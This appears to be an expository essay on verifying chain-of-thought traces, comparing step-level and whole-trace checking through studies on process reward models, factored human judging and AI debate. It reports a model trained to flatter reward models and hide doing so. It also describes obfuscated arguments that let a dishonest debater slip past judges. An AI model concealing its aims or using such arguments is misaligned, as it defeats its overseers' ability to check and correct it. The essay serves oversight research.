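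*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the paper with the "2 + 3 = 23" example, reports that 217 of 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought relied on the trace as an account of a model's internal computation, either in their methods or in claims about safety. A language model classified the papers. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers test this assumption and report the results, but continue to use traces for communication and monitoring.

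### What a checker can still establish

A reader can check whether a claim follows from its stated premises even when the text omits what caused the model to make it. For example, the explanation that carries the 1 proves that 36 + 59 = 95, even though the model added the numbers another way.

A careful enough checker could catch a wrong answer without knowing what caused it. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong options, so any trace that argued for one must have contained a false statement or a bad inference. If the hint bypassed the trace, the checker should find that the answer doesn't follow from the reasoning.

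Some hidden causes of a step show up as missing premises in the trace. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 and later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. The 13 is right, but nothing in the trace supports it, so a checker given the step's premises should reject the step. A reader couldn't repair the step with background knowledge alone, because the trace also contains the 16. If the model had instead recalled the answer and written a coherent argument for it, a reader would see nothing wrong, and only examining the model's internals could reveal the shortcut.

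But a checker can approve a step that the model reached for a bad reason. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, so the 0.8 that the model got by working backwards from the user's answer happens to be correct to one decimal place, and a checker who accepted that much rounding would pass it. If the user had suggested 3 instead of 4, the model would probably have written 0.6, and the same checker would have rejected it. Approving the 0.8 therefore doesn't show how the model would have responded to a different suggestion.

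This matters most for an overseer who wants to predict what a model will do. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to cater to the supposed tastes of the systems that score answers during training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. When someone asked for top law schools, it listed five and then added a reminder to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime. In 50 other continuations of the same reply, 42% mentioned calling 9-1-1 and 56% encouraged the user to vote. Suppressing the features linked to the supposed tastes reduced these rates to 6% and 0%. Checking this reply sentence by sentence would have the same limitation as checking a trace that way, although it was an ordinary reply. The law schools it listed are real and calling 9-1-1 about a crime is sensible advice, so someone could approve every sentence and have no reason to expect that the model,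 when asked for a one-line poem, would usually add a second rhyme about the poem it had just written.

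## Checking one part against checking the whole trace

Someone can approve every sentence of a text and still miss what is wrong with it, or reject a sentence whose mistake is corrected later. Suppose the model in the counting example lists only five multiples of 15, writes "so 5", and two lines later adds "wait, 90 too, so 6". A judge who saw only the question and the first of those lines should reject the line, even though the model's answer of 41 no longer depends on the mistake. The main argument for judging a trace whole is that the final argument has to hold, and a judge can't tell from one step whether the final argument uses it.

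### Mistakes that the model later corrects

The best evidence that harmless mistakes are common comes from the 2026 version of *ReasoningFlow*, which maps traces as networks. The researchers had language models map 1,260 traces and judge whether each inference in the maths and science traces was valid. In the traces of the three reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no links leading to the final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. But one harmful error is enough to spoil a trace, and at these rates a trace with 20 wrong steps would contain about three harmful ones on average.

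The models checked intermediate steps about 19 times per trace and a finished answer about six times. When a check led to an explicit correction, 84% of the new steps were valid, compared with 64% of the steps they replaced. The 64% is surprisingly high for steps that the model corrected, so either models often withdraw valid steps or some of the labels are wrong.

Some of the labels may be wrong. The automatic links matched human-drawn links with an F1 of only 0.65, and a missed link can make it look as if no later step used a harmful error. The model was given only the linked earlier steps when it judged each inference. So the strongest evidence for reading the whole trace comes from checking inferences against only their premises, combined with a map of the links across the whole trace.

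That combination suggests a way to judge the whole trace with less work. A checker could start at the answer, follow the links backwards and ignore errors in any step that the answer doesn't use. The "so 5" line would then not count against the trace. But the checker would also miss contrary results that the model disregarded, such as a recount that came to 40, so somebody would still have to look for those.

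### Rules for labelling steps

The usual rules for labelling steps come from a time when models rarely went back on what they had written. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to label the steps of solutions written by a version of GPT-4. A step was positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, for example if it was subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor suggestion. They used the 800,000 labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution.

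"Let's Verify Step by Step" labelled each solution only up to its first incorrect step, on the grounds that deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. To choose among many solutions to a problem, it multiplied the scores of each solution's steps and took the one with the highest product. This method picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. On questions from recent exams, it did so for 72.9%, while a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right did so for 63.8%.

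These results show that feedback on steps is useful, but not that a judge should be given less of the solution, because the reward model scored all the steps in one pass with the earlier text as context.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which the task is to find the earliest wrong step or conclude that there is none. The task stops at the first error because it is debatable whether steps that inherit an error are correct.

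Even with this rule, labelling was hard. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise but hesitated over competition problems until the researchers gave them reference solutions. Zheng's team discarded about 30% of the solutions to be labelled, mostly because no three of up to five annotators could agree.

The benchmark also shows that checking the final answer is not enough to judge a whole trace. On the GSM8K word problems, 3.5% of solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step. The figure was 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on one set of Olympiad problems and 51.8% on another.

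Researchers still use ProcessBench, as in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), but its solutions average only five to nine steps. When a model goes back and corrects itself, finding the first mistake doesn't show whether the solution is correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels the beginnings of traces instead of single steps, and counts a beginning as wrong if it contains any logical error. Under that rule, once the model writes "so 5", every longer beginning of the trace is also wrong, even after the model has found 90.

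Two labelling methods let the judge read what comes after the step it is labelling. The prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) includes the problem, the earlier steps, the step in question and everything after it. If the later text corrects a flaw in the step, the judge has to label the step incorrect, even if the model reached the right answer. In *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a judge reads complete traces that reached the right answer and labels each step. One label is for steps where the model needlessly doubts correct reasoning. A judge who had overlooked "but not both" in the question could easily give that label to "But that isn't what's asked, take it off again".

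These methods let the judge label a step both as wrong and as later corrected. A developer training a model to make fewer mistakes should care about the error, while someone deciding whether to trust the answer should care about whether it was corrected.

### Long proofs, whole and in pieces

Few studies directly compare checking parts with checking the whole on long texts, partly because labelling them is expensive. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), which introduced the DeltaBench collection, lists the cost of annotation as its first limitation. The most useful comparison so far uses proofs. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a proof as modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model then judges each module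 separately, seeing only that module, any premises it inherits and the statements of the results it uses. In a final call, the model reads all the objections, sets aside trivial ones such as typos, and gives a verdict.

The alternative was a single judge that read the original proof and listed the wrong steps. On 200 proofs of competition problems, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method flagged fewer correct steps as wrong. On 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected, the modular method found considerably more of the errors. False alarms are harder to count on the papers, because a paper may contain mistakes that nobody has reported.

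One of their examples shows how a narrow view can help. One lemma in a proof established that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {3, −5} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The judge of the later lemma was given the earlier one's exact wording and rejected the step. A judge reading the whole proof also sees both statements, but they may be pages apart.

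The research papers were harder as well as longer, so length may not explain the whole difference. Proofs are also not much like traces, because an author has already removed the false starts.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a system that checked 21 research-level proofs step by step and failed to verify three of the valid ones. In one case, a step depended on an object being linear, which mathematicians in the field take for granted. The model didn't know this convention and wouldn't add the assumption, so it couldn't verify the step. The system also had trouble with invalid proofs that presented false mathematics in a rigorous form, because each step looked sound to a model that didn't know the field. A judge with the same knowledge would probably make these mistakes even after reading the whole proof.

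Some recent research systems use both kinds of check. In *Solver Agent* (2026), one verifier receives only a step and the full text of the entries it depends on. A second verifier works through the solution from the answer back to the problem, and the system withholds the answer until that verifier approves. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a final verifier reads the assembled proof from beginning to end after other models have examined its parts. The verifier's instructions include the warning that "A ready local verdict is not itself a proof" and require it to compare the proof with the original problem. That comparison would catch a sound proof of the wrong theorem, an error that can occur even when every step is correct. These examples show how the systems are designed, but they don't measure how much each check contributes.

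### Ought's test with judges who saw one step

Ought tested whether people can evaluate an argument when each of them sees only one step. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim, whether it was true or false, with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations intended to undermine each step.

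Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was if the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. None of them saw the review or the rest of the argument. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

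There were 49 arguments with enough judgments to analyse, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Ought tested each in three versions, for a total of 2,722 judgments:

| | Claim alone (depth 0) | Claim and quotations (depth 1) | Claim, subclaims and quotations (depth 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Steps per argument | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
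| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |

At depth 2, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Rejecting all 49 claims would have been right for 25 of them, or 51%. So the judges did learn something from single steps, and they were usually right when they approved an argument.

These figures are probably too favourable. To turn several people's estimates into one verdict, Ought had to choose which estimate to use (the lowest, the median or something in between) and how high it had to be. It chose these settings afterwards, separately for each depth, to get the highest recall with a precision above 80% on the same arguments, and nobody tested them on new ones. At depth 2, it used roughly the lowest estimate for each step and required it to exceed 23%. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, precision fell to 60%, recall to 25% and accuracy to 55%.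 The settings mattered a great deal because the judges disagreed so much about individual steps. Ought called the analysis exploratory and said that it couldn't show whether depth 2 was really better than depth 1.

Ought also looked at the mistakes under a more lenient setting, which accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations in support called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and the review mentions that one of them is a college graduate. Ought describes the problem with probabilities. If $S$ is the claim, $q$ a quotation and $t$ the whole review, then

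$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \qquad \text{but} \qquad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

The rebuttal could have fixed this only if one short quotation cancelled the first, and the relevant details were scattered through the review.

Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Together these sound convincing, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims connects the excitement to the politics. Judges overlooked the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation can show that something is missing.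 Judges failed to notice missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims they accepted.

True claims fared worse when the evidence for them was spread thinly. One review conveyed clear approval of a film through a paragraph about a decent woman's bad week, though no sentence in it was about the film's quality. Cutting that paragraph into quotations loses most of the approval.

Checkers who see only a step's premises could fail in the same ways. More context would probably have helped with the "kids" and "brats", but the gap in the argument about China was visible in the step itself. We can't tell from the experiment how much context would have helped overall, because Ought had no group of ordinary judges who read whole reviews. The experts who read whole reviews also wrote the claims and decided which were true.

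### Flaws that nobody can locate

Reading the whole argument doesn't help if the flaw is too hard to find. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges. In their tests, people played the AI systems. In the structured version, the debaters broke their arguments into smaller claims and the judge decided only one of the smallest. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

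Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a famous number of 617 digits. A fast test proves that it has prime factors other than itself, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater who claims that it has none can pick a number X and argue as follows:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. So it has no prime factors.

Step 3 is false and follows from the first two steps, so at least one of those must also be false. The honest debater knows this but can't reliably say which one without factoring the number. Splitting the steps into narrower ranges doesn't help, because almost every narrow range contains no factors. A judge who examines one will almost always find that the dishonest debater is right about it.

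Barnes and Christiano didn't think this argument would fool anyone for long, because it looks so different from an honest one. They were more worried by debates about physics questions, where a debater could choose a subclaim that sounded relevant and had about an even chance of being false if the answer was wrong, then do this again many times. The resulting arguments looked much like honest ones, which were also long and would also collapse if any of many steps were wrong. In the honest arguments, a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to decide correctly, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

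If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of checking the wrong one. With a finished trace, someone can check every step, because all of them are on the page. Barnes and Christiano make the same point about debate, noting that with enough resources to check every step, the debaters could just write out their whole arguments for a checker to go through. But this works only if each step is small enough to judge. If a trace contains the line "no factor below X" with nothing to back it up, a checker can only reject the line or take it on trust.

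They also encountered arguments in which every claim was true but the overall impression was misleading. To address this, they added a question to each round: given these sub-questions and answers, which answer to the main question is better? Checking a trace requires asking the same question about the step from the last premises to the final answer.

### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks the argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. The prover then picks the subclaim the debate will continue with, and can bet that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. In the last round, a person's judgement decides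 the bet. In earlier rounds, the prover is rewarded for correctly predicting how the estimator's probability for a claim will differ from the one implied by the estimator's probabilities for its subclaims.

Suppose a dishonest prover divides the numbers below the square root of RSA-2048 into 100 ranges and claims that none contains a factor, when exactly one does. An estimator who doesn't know which one can assign each range a 99% chance of containing no factor, while assigning a 0% chance that all 100 contain none. The prover gains nothing on average by betting against the 99% estimates unless it can tell where the factor is. So the estimator wins without factoring the number.

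The main theorem has two halves, which rely on different assumptions. For an honest prover to win, it must be able to answer every question in its own breakdown, and the breakdown must be stable. Stability means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some fairly small number $\rho$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. To overturn the majority, at least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, which gives $\rho = 4$.

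A chain of 50 steps that all have to be right is much less stable. If exactly one random step is wrong each time, each step is wrong only 2% of the time but the conclusion always fails, so $\rho = 50$. Repeatedly splitting the chain in half lowers $\rho$ to 2 at each split, but the factors multiply to 64 over about six rounds. A long calculation or proof is therefore close to the worst case for this method. The researchers suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in a language like Lean and debate the less precise ones.

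The other half of the theorem is that a dishonest prover loses on average, even without stability. The protocol may therefore reject a correct but delicate argument, which the researchers consider the safer mistake. But the guarantee is an average over many questions, and the estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. The proof that a good enough estimator exists describes a procedure nobody could run, because it would need to know the true answers. The researchers leave it to experiments to determine whether ordinary training would find such an estimator. They also assume that the person's final judgements are reliable. The July 2026 version corrects a mistake in an earlier version's main theorem, caused by the definition of stability.

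The protocol doesn't apply directly to a finished trace, because it requires a prover who can respond to the estimates, but it does clarify what checking by parts needs. The human judge sees only one small claim, while the estimator sees the original question throughout and has to judge how likely the subclaims are to be true together.

### False alarms and reading costs

Checking every step separately also creates many chances to reject a good trace. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 2% of good steps, its errors are independent, and a trace passes only if every step does. A correct trace of 50 steps then passes with probability

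$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

To pass 90% of correct traces of this length, the checker could wrongly flag at most about 0.2% of good steps. Belkhiter's team found that traces on AIME problems averaged 469 steps. At that length, a checker that wrongly flags 2% of good steps would pass fewer than one correct trace in 10,000.

This estimate assumes that false alarms are independent. If they all fell in the same 2% of traces, 98% of correct traces would pass, and the actual rate is probably somewhere between that and the rate under independence. If a step fails only when two independent checks both flag it, the false-alarm rate drops to 0.04% and 98% of correct 50-step traces pass. But if each check catches 80% of bad steps, the two together catch only 64%. Multiplying step scores, as Lightman's team did, also penalizes long solutions, since one whose 50 steps each score 0.98 gets only 0.36 overall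 and may lose to a shorter one.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a series of small checks with one check of the whole claim. In its protocol, the bounds on the chance of passing a false claim multiply, so three checks that each let a false claim through at most 30% of the time would together let it through at most 2.7% of the time. But a true claim has to pass every check, and each check gets only part of the reviewer's time, so the series is better only if the smaller checks are easier by enough to make up for this. In a trace with a single bad step, the bounds don't multiply, because only the checker who gets that step has a chance to catch the mistake.

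The other cost is reading. Take a trace of 50 steps with 100 tokens each, and ignore the question, the instructions and whatever the checkers write:

| Method | Tokens read |
|---|---|
| One judge reads the whole trace once | 5,000 |
| A separate check of each step, with all earlier steps | 127,500 |
| A separate check of each step, with three premises | about 20,000 |
| The same, after searching all earlier steps for the premises | about 147,500 |

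The second row is 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), because the check of step 50 reads all 50 steps. The third is 100 × 50 × 4, because each check reads one step and its three premises. Three premises is a generous allowance, since steps in *ReasoningFlow* had 1.3 to 2.0 incoming links on average. The gap widens as the trace gets longer. For 469 steps of 28 tokens, the separate checks would read about 3.1 million tokens with full context and about 53,000 with three premises.

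The last row shows that the saving disappears if a model searches the earlier text again for every step. The saving remains if each step already lists its premises, or if one model reads the trace once and writes out the premises for all the steps, as in the method of Barkallah and colleagues. But that model would have to write about as many tokens as the checkers then read, and writing a token usually costs more than reading one.
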